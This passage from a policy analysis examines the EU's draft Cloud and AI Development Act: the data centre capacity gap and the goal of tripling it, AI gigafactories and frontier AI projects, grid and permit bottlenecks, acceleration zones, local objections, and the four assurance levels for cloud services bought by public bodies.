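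Draghi's diagnosis gives some reason to expect such effects. If the technology sector explains most of the productivity gap, Europe cannot close it just by making good use of other countries' technology. But that sector also includes software, chips and AI, and his figures do not show that cloud infrastructure is the part Europe most needs to own. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025) estimates the potential gain at €1.2 trillion from adopting AI and €450 billion from developing it, and identifies applications as the area where Europe's best opportunities lie. These are a consultancy's rough estimates, but they suggest that making the best cloud services harder to use could cost Europe more than a larger cloud industry would bring in.

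The case for ownership is stronger when it does not depend on growth. *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026), from the think tank the Centre for European Reform, separates economic aims from security aims and refers to the risks of a foreign "kill switch" and of snooping. The first risk has a precedent. After the US imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to a service he used, according to the Commission. A government could reasonably pay more for protection against that, much as it pays for insurance, without expecting faster growth. How much it should pay would depend on how sensitive the service was.

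## Computing power: the capacity gap and how the Act would close it

Besides protecting cloud services from foreign control, CADA's other main aim is to get more data centres built in the EU, whoever owns them. The Commission wants this because it estimates that the EU already has too few and that the shortage will get much worse.

### The size of the gap

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because power limits how many servers a building can run and cool. The European Commission puts the EU's capacity in 2025 at 12.4 GW, almost 3 GW short of demand. Without new policies, the Commission expects capacity to reach about 42 GW in 2036 and demand to exceed that by 19 GW.

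These numbers come from the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026). A group of firms led by the consultancy Technopolis carried out the study, which the Commission published in August, two months after the draft law. The researchers counted the commercial sites listed in an online directory, then added others from a survey and the publicly known sites of hyperscalers. They left out data centres that companies run for their own use, including most dedicated supercomputers.

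The supply figure is a count with some omissions, but the demand figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe demand for data centres that do not exist. Demand also depends on price, since customers would want less space if it cost more. Customers increasingly rent space before a data centre opens, and only 7.4% of space in the top European markets is vacant, a record low. Both are signs of a shortage, but since some space is empty, the shortage may be mostly in particular places or kinds of data centre.

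The forecast for 2036 depends heavily on the estimate for 2025. The Commission assumes that supply will grow by 12% a year and demand by 13%. If both grew by 12%, a gap of 3 GW would still widen to about 10 GW, because the market would be three and a half times as large. The study's other two scenarios give gaps of 12 GW and 23 GW.

The EU has about 20% of the world's data centre capacity and the US 42%, although their economies are of similar size. That implies about 26 GW in the US. The Commission also cites an older comparison, in which Europe had 1 MW per 100,000 people in 2022 and the US had 12. That would put US capacity at about 40 GW three years earlier, so the two comparisons must be measuring different things.

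Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* cites a count by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, which found two areas with more than 1 GW of data centres in Europe, two in China and seven in the US. The count does not show how many AI chips those data centres contain.

Capacity is also unevenly spread within the EU, with 65% of it in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. A signal takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. The Commission considers the longer delay a handicap for a financial technology company in Warsaw. The delay could matter for automated trading, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice it.

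### What tripling would take

Tripling 12.4 GW means adding about 25 GW to reach 37.2 GW. The Commission has given inconsistent deadlines for this. Its impact assessment gives 2030, while the memorandum accompanying the draft says "in the next five-to-seven years", which from June 2026 means 2031 to 2033. The AI Continent Action Plan used almost the same phrase 14 months earlier, when it meant 2030 to 2032.

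Capacity has to grow by about 25% a year to triple in five years (1.25⁵ ≈ 3), or by about 17% a year to triple in seven. The table compares both rates with the growth the Commission expects without CADA, starting from 12.4 GW in 2025.

| Path | Growth per year | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 12% | 21.9 GW | 27.4 GW |
| Tripling in seven years | 17% | 27.2 GW | 37.2 GW |
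| Tripling in five years | 25% | 37.2 GW | – |

At 12% a year, capacity would triple anyway, but not until about 2035.

The seven-year path requires an average of 3.5 GW of new capacity a year, and the five-year path 5 GW. The Commission expected customers in Europe, including the UK, to take up 854 MW of new capacity in 2025, which would be a record. This figure probably omits much of what hyperscalers build for themselves, since growth of 12% would mean about 1.5 GW a year. Even if the EU now adds 1.5 GW a year, it would have to build two to three times as fast.

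Announced projects will supply some of this. But around half of Europe's new and planned capacity is in the five established hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where connecting a data centre to the grid can take seven to ten years. The Commission also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that about 20% of announced projects worldwide will be significantly delayed or scaled down.

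The Commission forecasts that the measures it chose would bring data centre capacity to about 60 GW in 2036, close to its estimate of demand. It also considered designating the areas for new data centres itself, but expected this to result in only about 54 GW. A central body would become a bottleneck, while national governments can handle many projects in parallel. The EU would therefore leave most of the practical work to member states.

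To reach 60 GW in 2036, capacity would have to grow by about 15% a year, and at that rate it would triple around 2033. So even if the forecast is right, the EU would miss the 2030 goal and only just meet the latest of the other deadlines.

The forecast is probably too early as well. It assumes that the measures start to work in 2027, but a footnote in the same document gives late 2027 as the expected end of negotiations on CADA and early 2029 as the date the law would take effect. Member states would then have six months to designate acceleration zones. A data centre currently takes 32 months on average from planning to opening, and the Commission hopes to cut this by 14 months. Even with that cut, a project begun in one of the new zones would be very unlikely to open before 2031. Whether the EU triples its capacity by 2030 therefore depends almost entirely on what companies are planning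 without CADA.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In these figures, a gigawatt of ordinary servers counts the same as a gigawatt of AI chips, even though AI infrastructure can cost ten to thirty times as much as a general-purpose data centre. Training also requires large sites, while finished models increasingly run in small data centres near users, according to the European Commission's 2025 slides, *The future of EU cloud policy*.

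CADA's data centre chapter mostly concerns general capacity. For training AI models, the EU relies on AI factories and AI gigafactories, which it launched before CADA. The draft would only oblige member states to include investment in such facilities in their national strategies.

AI factories give users computing time and technical help. They use supercomputers that the EU and member states buy together through a partnership called EuroHPC. The EU and member states planned to spend €10 billion on supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites in 16 countries. JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 AI chips, was among the machines already running, but many other sites were still waiting for new equipment.

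A gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced chips. The AI Continent Action Plan provided for up to five of them, with a €20 billion fund to help attract private investors. By June 2025, companies and governments had put forward 60 possible sites in 16 member states, though these were only expressions of interest. The European Commission had hoped to open the official competition by the end of that year, but the Council did not adopt the necessary change to EuroHPC's rules until January 2026. In June 2026 the Commission still described the deployment of both AI factories and gigafactories as "ongoing".

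Gigafactories could make a big difference to European companies that train models, but they would contribute little to the tripling goal. Each one's 100,000 chips would need very roughly 200 MW, including servers and cooling, so all five would supply about 1 GW of the 25 GW the EU would have to add.

### Frontier AI priority projects

Articles 8 and 9 of the draft do deal with training. They would give selected projects time on public computers to develop frontier AI, which under the draft's definition includes versatile models that only come close to the best existing ones. The Commission would invite applications through open calls. A project would have to contribute to one of the "grand challenges", large research goals listed in an annex, and meet three criteria:

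1. It is a pioneering project that supports and scales up frontier AI technology.
2. A European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which several member states run a joint digital project, carries it out, or another legal entity eligible for EU funding does. At least three member states take part.
3. Those member states pool computing time and other resources for it.

The Commission "may" recognise a project that meets these criteria, so it would be free to refuse one.

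The Commission requires several countries to take part because frontier AI is expensive and technically complex. A company could probably lead a project, but it would have to wait for three governments to agree on their contributions, in a field where competitors release new models every few months. The draft sets no minimum contribution for each country and no technical test of whether a project has a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. The Commission would have to judge each project's chances when it chose between applications.

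Under Article 9, the EU would have to "at least match" the AI computing time that member states give to a priority project. It would use its own share of time on EuroHPC's machines, to the extent that time was available. Money and staff from member states would not count towards the match. The draft's recitals protect projects that already have computing time, so the Commission could not simply take it away from them.

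Suppose that three member states contribute 10, 6 and 4 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. The EU would owe the project at least another 20 million. But if other users had already booked all but 12 million hours of the EU's share, the project would get only those 12 million, for a total of 32 million instead of 40 million. On 10,000 chips, that is 133 days of computing rather than 167.

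If member states also contributed 10 million hours to a second priority project, the EU would owe the two projects 30 million hours but still have only 12 million. According to the recitals, it should match contributions "on a proportional basis", which could mean 8 million hours for the first project and 4 million for the second. But Article 9 itself has no rule for dividing the hours when there are too few, so the EU might instead serve the first project in full before giving the second any.

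Matching would move computing time from some users to others without adding any chips. Gigafactories could make the duty worth more if the EU received computing time there in return for its money. Even without them, this is fairly traditional industrial policy, because officials would pick a few projects and give them something scarce and expensive. For other AI projects, namely those in industry, robots and vehicles, and public services, the EU and member states would only have to "endeavour" to provide enough computing time.

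### Monitoring without a target

Article 15 would require the Commission to track the EU's computing capacity, the demand for it, and the gap between the two. The Commission could also work with member states to identify areas with too little capacity. These areas could then become acceleration zones, and data centres in them would qualify more easily as strategic projects.

None of the draft's articles on data centres sets a figure or a deadline for capacity. The goal of tripling capacity appears in the accompanying memorandum, which would not become law. The recitals allow the Commission to recommend measures when it finds a capacity gap, but member states could ignore its advice.

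The Commission's impact assessment considered a stronger measure, an EU-wide capacity target in megawatts that member states would have to reach together by 2035. The target belonged to a set of nationally run measures that formed part of the preferred option, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The draft kept only the monitoring. A target could still come later, because the recitals ask the Commission to review the goals of the Digital Decade programme, the EU's list of digital targets for 2030. The programme has a target for small "edge" computing sites near users, but none for data centres.

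A binding target might not have achieved much. Private companies build most data centres, and a government cannot order them to build more. If the EU fell short, it would also be hard to say which country was at fault. But a legal target would have given the Parliament and the public a fixed figure by which to judge the Commission. Without one, the Commission can change the date, as it has in effect already done. The Commission would also be measuring both the gap and its own success in closing it, so outsiders would need to see how it estimates demand.

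### Who would own the new data centres

American companies would probably use most of the new capacity. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. If they took the same share of the 25 GW needed to triple the EU's capacity, they would use about 16 GW, more than the EU's entire capacity in 2025.

They could rent space in some of those buildings instead of owning them. Many data centre operators rent out space and like having a hyperscaler as a tenant because it gives them a quicker return on their investment. A European operator could therefore own a building in which Amazon runs the servers. The operator would collect the rent, but Amazon would still control the cloud service and earn the revenue from it.

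CADA's rules on data centre capacity apply regardless of who owns a company, so European companies would get no preference over American ones. Member states would have to ensure that land, power and other resources in acceleration zones were allocated on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". They would also have to prevent companies from reserving resources on speculation. The Commission reports that large cloud providers buy land and reserve electricity without building anything, so this rule could help smaller European companies find sites. More data centre space could also help them, since they now often have to take what the hyperscalers leave, on worse terms.

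This may explain why the data centre industry likes this part of the draft. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA, 2026), whose members include European and international operators, welcomed the acceleration zones and called the law "an important first step". It also asked for clearer permit timelines and continued investment in the electricity grid.

If hyperscalers built most of the new data centres, Europe would be building them only in a limited sense. Governments would have changed what companies build and where, as they do when they persuade a foreign carmaker to open a plant. European users would have more computing power nearby, and the EU could regulate the buildings. But most of the profits and expertise from running the cloud would go to American companies, and Europe would depend on them as much as before.

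European ownership would support a stronger version of the claim, particularly if European companies also ran the cloud services inside, but it would be hard to finance. Poland Insight reports that Allianz Trade puts the cost of tripling capacity at €100 billion on top of the €200 billion that the EU announced in 2025 for AI investment. The extra €100 billion is more than 270 times what OVHcloud invested in its 2025 financial year, and only €51 million of that investment went into infrastructure and networks. Property investors, telecoms companies or pension funds could invest more, but they would want reliable tenants, and the most reliable are currently the hyperscalers.

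## Energy, land and permits

A new data centre needs electricity, a site and permission to build. CADA is meant to make all three easier to get, mainly through Articles 10 to 13, which would give member states new duties. Electricity is the hardest to provide, and the draft could do less about it than about permits.

### Why electricity is the limit

European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi's 2024 report. A 50 MW data centre that uses 80% of its maximum power on average consumes about 350,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so a price of €100 per MWh instead of €40 would cost its operator an extra €21 million annually. The operator may accept that if its customers need servers nearby. A company training a model has less reason to accept it, because models can be trained almost anywhere.

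Using less electricity would also narrow the gap. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, julsimon argues that halving the power an AI workload uses would in effect halve one of Europe's biggest disadvantages. The Leadership Initiatives would support research on cooling, energy storage and the use of waste heat, but the results would take years to reach ordinary data centres.

The wait for a grid connection is often a bigger obstacle than the price. The Commission says it can last seven to ten years in Europe's five main hubs. A 50 MW data centre uses about as much electricity as 100,000 households, so the network operator may first have to build a substation or a high-voltage line, which needs its own permits. Where network operators handle requests in order of arrival, a speculative project can delay one that is ready to build. In Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role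 in EU plan to triple data center capacity*, Alex Cordovil, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, calls tripling capacity "a power problem first". He thinks less paperwork would help but would not produce power where the grid connection is the constraint.

Data centres still use a fairly small share of the EU's electricity. The Commission counted 12.4 GW of capacity in 2025, which would consume about 109 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full power, or roughly 4% of EU demand. Three times that capacity would use the equivalent of about 12% of today's demand. The real figures are probably lower, since most data centres run well below full power.

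However, the load is very uneven. Data centres use 22% of the electricity on Ireland's grid, according to the Balanced Economy Project's *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites a McKinsey estimate that demand for data centres in Europe will rise from about 10 GW in 2024 to 35 GW in 2030. If a grid connection takes seven years, the network for much of that demand should already be under construction.

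### One data centre, step by step

A European cloud company that wanted to build a 50 MW data centre on the site of a closed steelworks could not use the faster procedure until the national government had made the site part of an acceleration zone.

Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one zone. When choosing it, the government would have to consider the area's present and future grid capacity, its network connections, whether nearby buildings could use the waste heat, and a preference for previously developed ("brownfield") land. A former steelworks would do well on these points, since heavy industry often leaves high-capacity power lines behind. But the government would only have to consider these factors, so it could still choose undeveloped land. The draft sets no minimum size for a zone, so a single business park might be enough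 to comply.

The government would analyse the zone's current and future energy needs, the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, and what infrastructure is missing, and would repeat the analysis at least every three years. Network operators would then have to take "due account" of it in their development plans, which set out the lines and substations they intend to build.

The European Commission hopes this will lead to anticipatory investment, in which operators build for customers who have not yet applied. If the analysis forecast 300 MW of demand at the steelworks, for example, the operator could start on a large substation when the first 50 MW data centre arrived. If the other companies never came, households and businesses might pay for the unused part through their network charges. Governments could also avoid some of the analysis, because Article 10 requires it only "where appropriate".

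The company would have a right to help from a single information point, an office that would support it throughout the project's life. This office could coordinate planning and building permits, environmental assessments, water use and the application for a grid connection. A member state could give this role to the office that already helps telecoms companies lay broadband cables. The office could save the company a lot of searching and repetition, but it could not approve the data centre because other authorities would still take the decisions.

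The government would first have to assess the zone as a whole and issue an aggregated baseline permit for it. Data centre companies would then need separate permits only for activities the baseline permit did not cover. The benefit would grow with each additional data centre, because all of them could rely on the same assessment of the area's traffic, water and wildlife.

Authorities would have 12 months to complete the permit procedure from the day the company submitted a "comprehensive application". If national law had a special status for projects of the highest national significance, the data centre would receive it. Countries without such a status would not have to create one.

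The Commission designed this procedure specifically for data centres. Its proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would speed up permits for factories but covers only manufacturing.

### What the permit would leave out

The draft describes the baseline permit in two different ways. According to recital 41, it should cover the permits that data centres in the zone commonly need, except those for the grid connection. Article 13(2) excludes all "installation-specific permits".

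The difference could determine how useful the permit is. A building permit depends on the drawings of a particular building, and a permit for backup generators depends on how many there are and what they emit. The zone's baseline permit might include both under the recital, but under the article the company at the steelworks would probably have to apply for each, and the baseline permit would cover little more than land use and the general environmental assessment. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the company would be unwise to rely on the recital's broader version.

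Both versions probably leave out the grid connection, since each connection serves a particular site. The 12-month limit might not cover it either, because a network operator usually grants a connection by contract, outside the permit procedure. Suppose the company applies for its permits and its connection on the same day, and needs 18 months for construction once it has the permits. If the connection takes two years, cutting the permit time from 24 months to 12 would move the opening from month 42 to month 30. If the connection takes eight years, the data centre opens in month 96 whether the permits take 12 months or 24.

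Acceleration zones would work best where the grid has spare capacity, or where operators build early because of the energy analysis. Faster permits alone might change very little in Dublin or Frankfurt.

The 12-month limit also has weaknesses. The draft does not define a comprehensive application or set a deadline for authorities to confirm that they have received one, so they could keep asking for documents for months before the 12 months began. If they then missed the limit, they would face no penalty under Article 13, and the company would not receive its permits automatically.

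The dates for the zones also conflict. Article 10 requires member states to designate them within six months of the law's entry into force, but under Article 48 the law would apply only after 12 months. If CADA entered into force on 1 January 2028, governments would have to designate zones by July 2028, but the duty to do so would not apply until January 2029. Lawmakers could easily correct this by making Article 10 apply earlier. The baseline permit would be harder to fix because the draft sets no deadline for it. A government could designate the steelworks on time and then spend two years on the assessments it needs before issuing the permit.

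### The environmental fast track

The quickest part of the procedure depends on another draft law, a regulation the Commission proposed in December 2025 to speed up environmental assessments across the EU. That regulation includes a "toolbox" for strategic sectors. Under CADA, every data centre in an acceleration zone would count as a strategic project for that regulation and could use the toolbox.

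The first tool, set out in the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025), concerns "overriding public interest" under EU laws on water, birds and natural habitats. Suppose the steelworks stands beside a protected wetland. Normally, a developer may damage such a site only if there is no suitable alternative, an overriding public interest justifies the damage, and someone compensates for the loss, for example by restoring another wetland. The toolbox would make it easier for the data centre to meet the public interest condition.

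The regulation would also set deadlines for the stages of an assessment, which authorities could extend by 30 days in exceptional cases, according to *The EU's proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Member states could stop opponents from raising arguments in court that they had not raised while the authorities were considering the project, if the opponents had received the necessary information in time. The firm expects its clients to welcome the deadlines but finds it unclear how much they would speed up whole projects.

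Environmental groups think the fast track could itself cause delays. The EEB's *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026) warns that rigid deadlines and tacit approval, which treats an authority's silence as consent for some steps, would give authorities more work without more staff. They might then refuse many projects. ECOS's *Better, faster, stronger* (2026) predicts "more permit fragility than certainty" and asks lawmakers to delete the toolbox. The objection is serious for developers too, because a court can cancel a permit that an authority issued too quickly.

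The toolbox has also met opposition in the Parliament. The Parliament's rapporteur, Emma Wiesner, proposed removing it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. A Commission official replied that speeding up all projects equally "would not be realistic" and could jeopardise the truly strategic ones. The Parliament adopted its position in November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, and still has to agree on a final text with the Council. If they dropped the toolbox, CADA's reference to it would have no effect. Data centres in the zones would keep the baseline permit and the 12-month limit but have to meet the ordinary environmental tests.

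### Strategic projects

Article 14 would let the Commission select individual data centres, inside or outside the zones, as strategic projects. It would invite applications through open calls, and a project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services, such as health care, research or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps keep the electricity grid stable, for instance by adding large clean power plants and storage on the same site.
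- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes significantly to the local economy.

Data centres could qualify by meeting very different combinations of these criteria. One could serve hospitals and bring capacity to a region that has little, without being especially green or using any European technology. Only the criterion on chips and servers directly favours European industry, and an applicant could qualify without meeting it.

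The Commission "may" select a project that meets two criteria, so it would have discretion. But Article 14 attaches hardly any practical advantage to being selected. A project that lost its status would lose "all rights connected to that status", but the article does not list any. The law firm Arthur Cox says strategic projects would get an 18-month permit limit outside the zones and access to the environmental toolbox, but neither is in Article 14. The 18 months come from a financial statement attached to the draft, in which the Commission gives a general goal for 2030 that operators throughout the EU should obtain all their permits, including those for energy access, within that time.

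| Benefit under the draft | Data centre in an acceleration zone | Strategic project outside a zone |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the permit procedure | 12 months | None |
| Aggregated baseline permit | Yes | No |
| Right to help from the information point | Yes | No |
| Environmental toolbox | Yes | No |
| Better access to public support | No | Yes, according to the recitals |

A company that wanted to build quickly would gain more from locating in a zone than from obtaining strategic project status. The status would matter mainly for funding, because the recitals call for EU support, including a funding seal, and allow for national aid. Strategic projects would therefore amount to industrial policy only if governments or the EU funded them.

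### Power contracts, grids and sustainability

CADA would also encourage power purchase agreements, long-term contracts in which a company buys electricity at an agreed price, often from a particular wind or solar farm. These protect the buyer from sudden price rises and give the producer a reliable income, which makes new plants easier to finance. But the draft mentions them only in a recital, under which member states should remove unjustified barriers. The contracts also do not add grid capacity, so a wind farm in northern Germany would be of little use to a data centre near Frankfurt if the lines between them were full.

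Data centres could often get power sooner if they accepted interruptions. Under a flexible connection agreement, the network operator may reduce a customer's supply when the grid is busy. The data centre would then switch to batteries or postpone non-urgent work, such as training a model. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission, in its roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy, asks national regulators to create frameworks for these agreements. The Commission also planned to publish a model agreement between public authorities, data centre operators and energy companies in the second half of 2026.

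For the grid, CADA relies largely on the European Grids Package, which the Commission presented in December 2025. The package encourages member states to stop connecting customers purely in order of arrival and to consider how ready a project is and how well it suits the grid. If speculative projects were ahead of the steelworks in the queue, this could help it more than any of CADA's permit rules.

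A draft directive in the same package would speed up permits for energy infrastructure. In April 2026 a draft report from the Parliament's Industry Committee proposed tighter deadlines, more tacit approval and fewer environmental assessments for low-impact projects, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers push faster energy permits with fewer environmental hurdles* (2026). Niels Fuglsang, the Danish MEP in charge of the directive, told Euronews (2026) that he supported tacit approval to keep slow administration from delaying projects. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, objects to both the directive and the regulation on environmental assessments because it thinks they would lower standards instead of removing the real bottlenecks.

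CADA would largely leave environmental standards for data centres to member states. Those that set sustainability requirements in their zones would have to use indicators from an existing EU reporting scheme, including energy use, water use and heat reuse, but the indicators do not set minimum standards. One country could require operators to reuse a fifth of their waste heat while its neighbour required nothing, although the Commission wants to avoid a "race to the bottom". An EU label that rates data centres may help customers compare them from 2027, but a data centre would not need a good rating to use the faster procedure.

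In 2020 the Commission had a more specific aim than it does now, and announced initiatives to make data centres climate-neutral by 2030. It did not renew that aim in its priorities for 2024 to 2029, as Irion points out in *Submission to the Public Consultation on the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

### The industry's view

The data centre industry likes the zones because they would offer sites that authorities had already examined. EUDCA also supports the single information points and suggests that member states set up expert taskforces to speed up permits. It approves of using the existing sustainability indicators, since this spares companies a second set of reports. But it wants the rules to account for local conditions, presumably because cooling a data centre is easier in Finland than in southern Spain. It asks for more skilled workers and better access to renewable energy and to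 non-drinkable water for cooling. CCIA Europe (2026), which opposes the cloud sovereignty rules, supports the goal of tripling capacity but thinks Europe should reach it by attracting investment.

Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecoms companies, is more critical. It welcomes CADA overall but fears that a procedure limited to the zones would create a "two-speed" system, in which large data centres in the zones get quick permits while smaller ones elsewhere wait. It also fears that a few big companies could use their money to take up most of the space and power in the zones. Connect Europe would extend the simpler procedures to all data centres, including small "edge" sites, and wants the law to state clearly that upgrades to existing data centres qualify.

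Connect Europe's members would benefit from these changes. They are turning their telephone exchanges into edge sites, and Connect Europe asks for public money to support this work. The draft also meets some of its concerns. According to the recitals, the zones should help companies expand and modernise data centres as well as build new ones. The information points would have to pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, and member states would have to prevent speculative reservations. Governments could also limit the size of data centres in a zone to keep space for smaller operators.

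Connect Europe's argument is strongest for existing buildings outside the zones. Converting a telephone exchange that already has a good power supply may be quicker than building on new land, but the draft would not speed up such conversions. But if every project were fast-tracked, permit offices would have no priorities. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the simpler procedure to upgrades that need little extra grid capacity.

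### Local and environmental objections

In a November 2026 position paper, researchers at the University of Amsterdam call CADA "Not the Industrial Policy the EU Needs". They doubt that the Commission has explained why data centres should get priority over other users of energy, water, land and grid capacity, and they find that the draft does not adequately protect the environment or local communities (University of Amsterdam, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy*, 2026).

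The Commission justifies this treatment in the recitals by arguing that data centres make the EU more resilient and help it meet its climate goals, for example by supporting smarter grids and transport systems. Some data centres do this, but any data centre in a zone would receive the same treatment, whether it managed a power grid or stored personal videos. If a housing estate, a factory and a data centre all needed the last free capacity at a substation, the Commission's general reasons would not be enough to decide between them.

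Many people who live near data centres want to stop new ones. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) reports that thousands of protesters marched in Dublin in early November 2026 to demand a moratorium on large projects, and that thousands more protested in cities including Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, says the industry employs less than 1% of Irish workers. That figure excludes jobs at companies that use the data centres, but those companies could be anywhere in Europe, while the pressure is on Ireland's grid.

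CADA could make such conflicts worse by changing when residents have a say. EU law generally requires authorities to consult the public when they assess the environmental effects of a plan, so people near the steelworks could comment while the government was preparing the zone. But they might not yet know which company would build there, how many generators it would install or how much water it would use. By the time a company applied, the zone's permit would already have settled some of the questions they cared about. If the government had also restricted new arguments in court, it might be too late to raise others.

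The draft gives the information points a role in informing the public, "with the aim of increasing public acceptance". This would help residents who lack information, but not those who understand a project and still oppose it. In the AI Policy Bulletin (2026), Salvatore d'Ambrosio argues that towns should get a voice, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments. According to the article, residents' opposition stopped or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion in total, between January and March 2026.

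Europe has different planning laws, but projects there can also fail when towns turn against them. A company could offer to heat nearby homes, pay for a new substation or limit its use of drinking water, and the government could make such promises a condition of the permit. CADA would neither prevent nor require this. Governments choosing a zone would have to consider waste heat, the most obvious benefit a data centre can offer its neighbours, but would not have to make companies supply it.

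## Which cloud services public bodies could buy

Title IV of the draft CADA, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require public bodies throughout the EU to use cloud services that hold one of four grades, called Union assurance levels. Even a town that had turned away a new data centre would have to follow this rule when it bought email or file storage. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the requirement as probably the most consequential part of CADA, and the CER calls the cloud rules the centrepiece of the June package.

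### The four levels

Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the criteria for each level. To reach a level, a service would also have to meet all the criteria of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Only from a country the Commission has recognised | Not allowed |
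| Staff | No general rule | Located in the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Technical support | May come from abroad, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from EU residents and firms free of foreign control | As level 3 |
| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed, with audits and an exit plan | Allowed, with audits and an exit plan | Only if no foreign company controls its development |
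| Cybersecurity | State of the art | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

Level 1 would mainly require a provider to have a legal establishment in the EU and to keep its servers and its customers' data there, unless the public body explicitly asked for something else. Foreign-owned providers could qualify unless they were under the control of a country that makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. This criterion would shut Chinese-controlled providers out of nearly all public contracts, because China has had such a rule since 2021, but it would not affect American providers.

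At level 2, a provider with a foreign owner would have to take legal, technical and organisational measures to prevent the owner or its government from reading customers' data, interrupting the service, or making the provider apply foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. An American company might set up a European subsidiary with its own staff and a copy of the source code, and let customers hold their own encryption keys. Customer-held keys work well for stored files but less well for an online office suite, which usually has to decrypt a document before anyone can search or edit it.

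The Commission seems ambivalent about such arrangements. It argues in the recitals that the "sovereign" versions already on the market leave the core problems unsolved, but an auditor could approve an improved version at level 2 under Annex II.

Level 3 adds an ownership test, but the software could still be American. The provider would have to block any remote features that could disrupt the service, have the source code of security-relevant parts audited, and plan how to replace the software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, already sells Google's cloud technology in France on roughly this model. If S3NS reached level 3, Google would earn money from a service that it could not offer at that level itself.

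Level 4 would rule that out unless the European company also controlled the software's development. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has confirmed that only European companies could reach this level, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

Annex II does not cover hardware at any level, so even a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion object to this in their November 2026 report for Open Future, because software and hardware dependence are closely connected. But Europe makes no equivalent to the best American AI chips, and a rule against them would leave public bodies with very few AI services to buy.

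### How a provider would qualify

For level 1, a provider would assess itself and publish a statement that it meets the criteria. A small or medium-sized company's statement would immediately count in every member state. A larger provider would also have to send its evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment.

For the other levels, the provider would pay an independent auditor to examine things like its ownership, employment contracts and data flows. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor also could not have audited the same provider under CADA in the previous ten years, although it could carry out the annual reviews that follow an audit. If only a few firms had the necessary expertise, the ten-year rule could make auditors hard to find.

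The national authority would then have 60 days to assess the evidence, and normally up to 30 more if it needed further information. If it intended to approve the service, the other member states would have 60 days to object, so even an uncontested application could take 150 days after the audit. If the authority stood by its decision despite an objection, the objecting country could take the dispute to the Commission. The Commission's decision would be binding, but the draft sets no deadline for it.

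Ireland and Luxembourg would probably handle the hyperscalers' applications, since Microsoft and Google run much of their European cloud business from Dublin and Amazon runs its own from Luxembourg. Regulators in other countries have long complained that Ireland is too lenient with American companies under the GDPR. CADA would at least let them object before a decision took effect. Warso and Irion would rather have an independent board of national authorities make the final decision, because they consider the Commission more exposed to geopolitical pressure.

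The Commission would also have to review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them by delegated act, a type of EU rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. A provider could therefore lose its level even if its service had not changed.

It is also unclear which cybersecurity certificates providers would need. The EU has worked for years on a certification scheme for cloud services but has not adopted it. Until it does, national schemes would apply, and in countries without one, providers would have to show that they met the highest standards under EU law. A provider in France might need the demanding SecNumCloud certificate, while a competitor elsewhere could reach the same level without it.

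### The US CLOUD Act and the six conditions

The US passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored on a server in Ireland. The act requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Investigators need a legal order, and generally a judge's warrant to read the content of messages, but no European court has to approve the order and the customer may never be told. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far.

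Under Article 18, the Commission could open level 3 to providers from a foreign country if that country met all six conditions below. The right-hand column gives a rough assessment of whether the US meets each one.

| Condition for the country | The US |
|---|---|
| The EU has formally found that it protects personal data adequately | Partly met, since the EU's decision covers only companies that have joined a special scheme |
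| It cannot use its control over a provider to obtain data in ways that conflict with the Data Act | Doubtful, because of the CLOUD Act |
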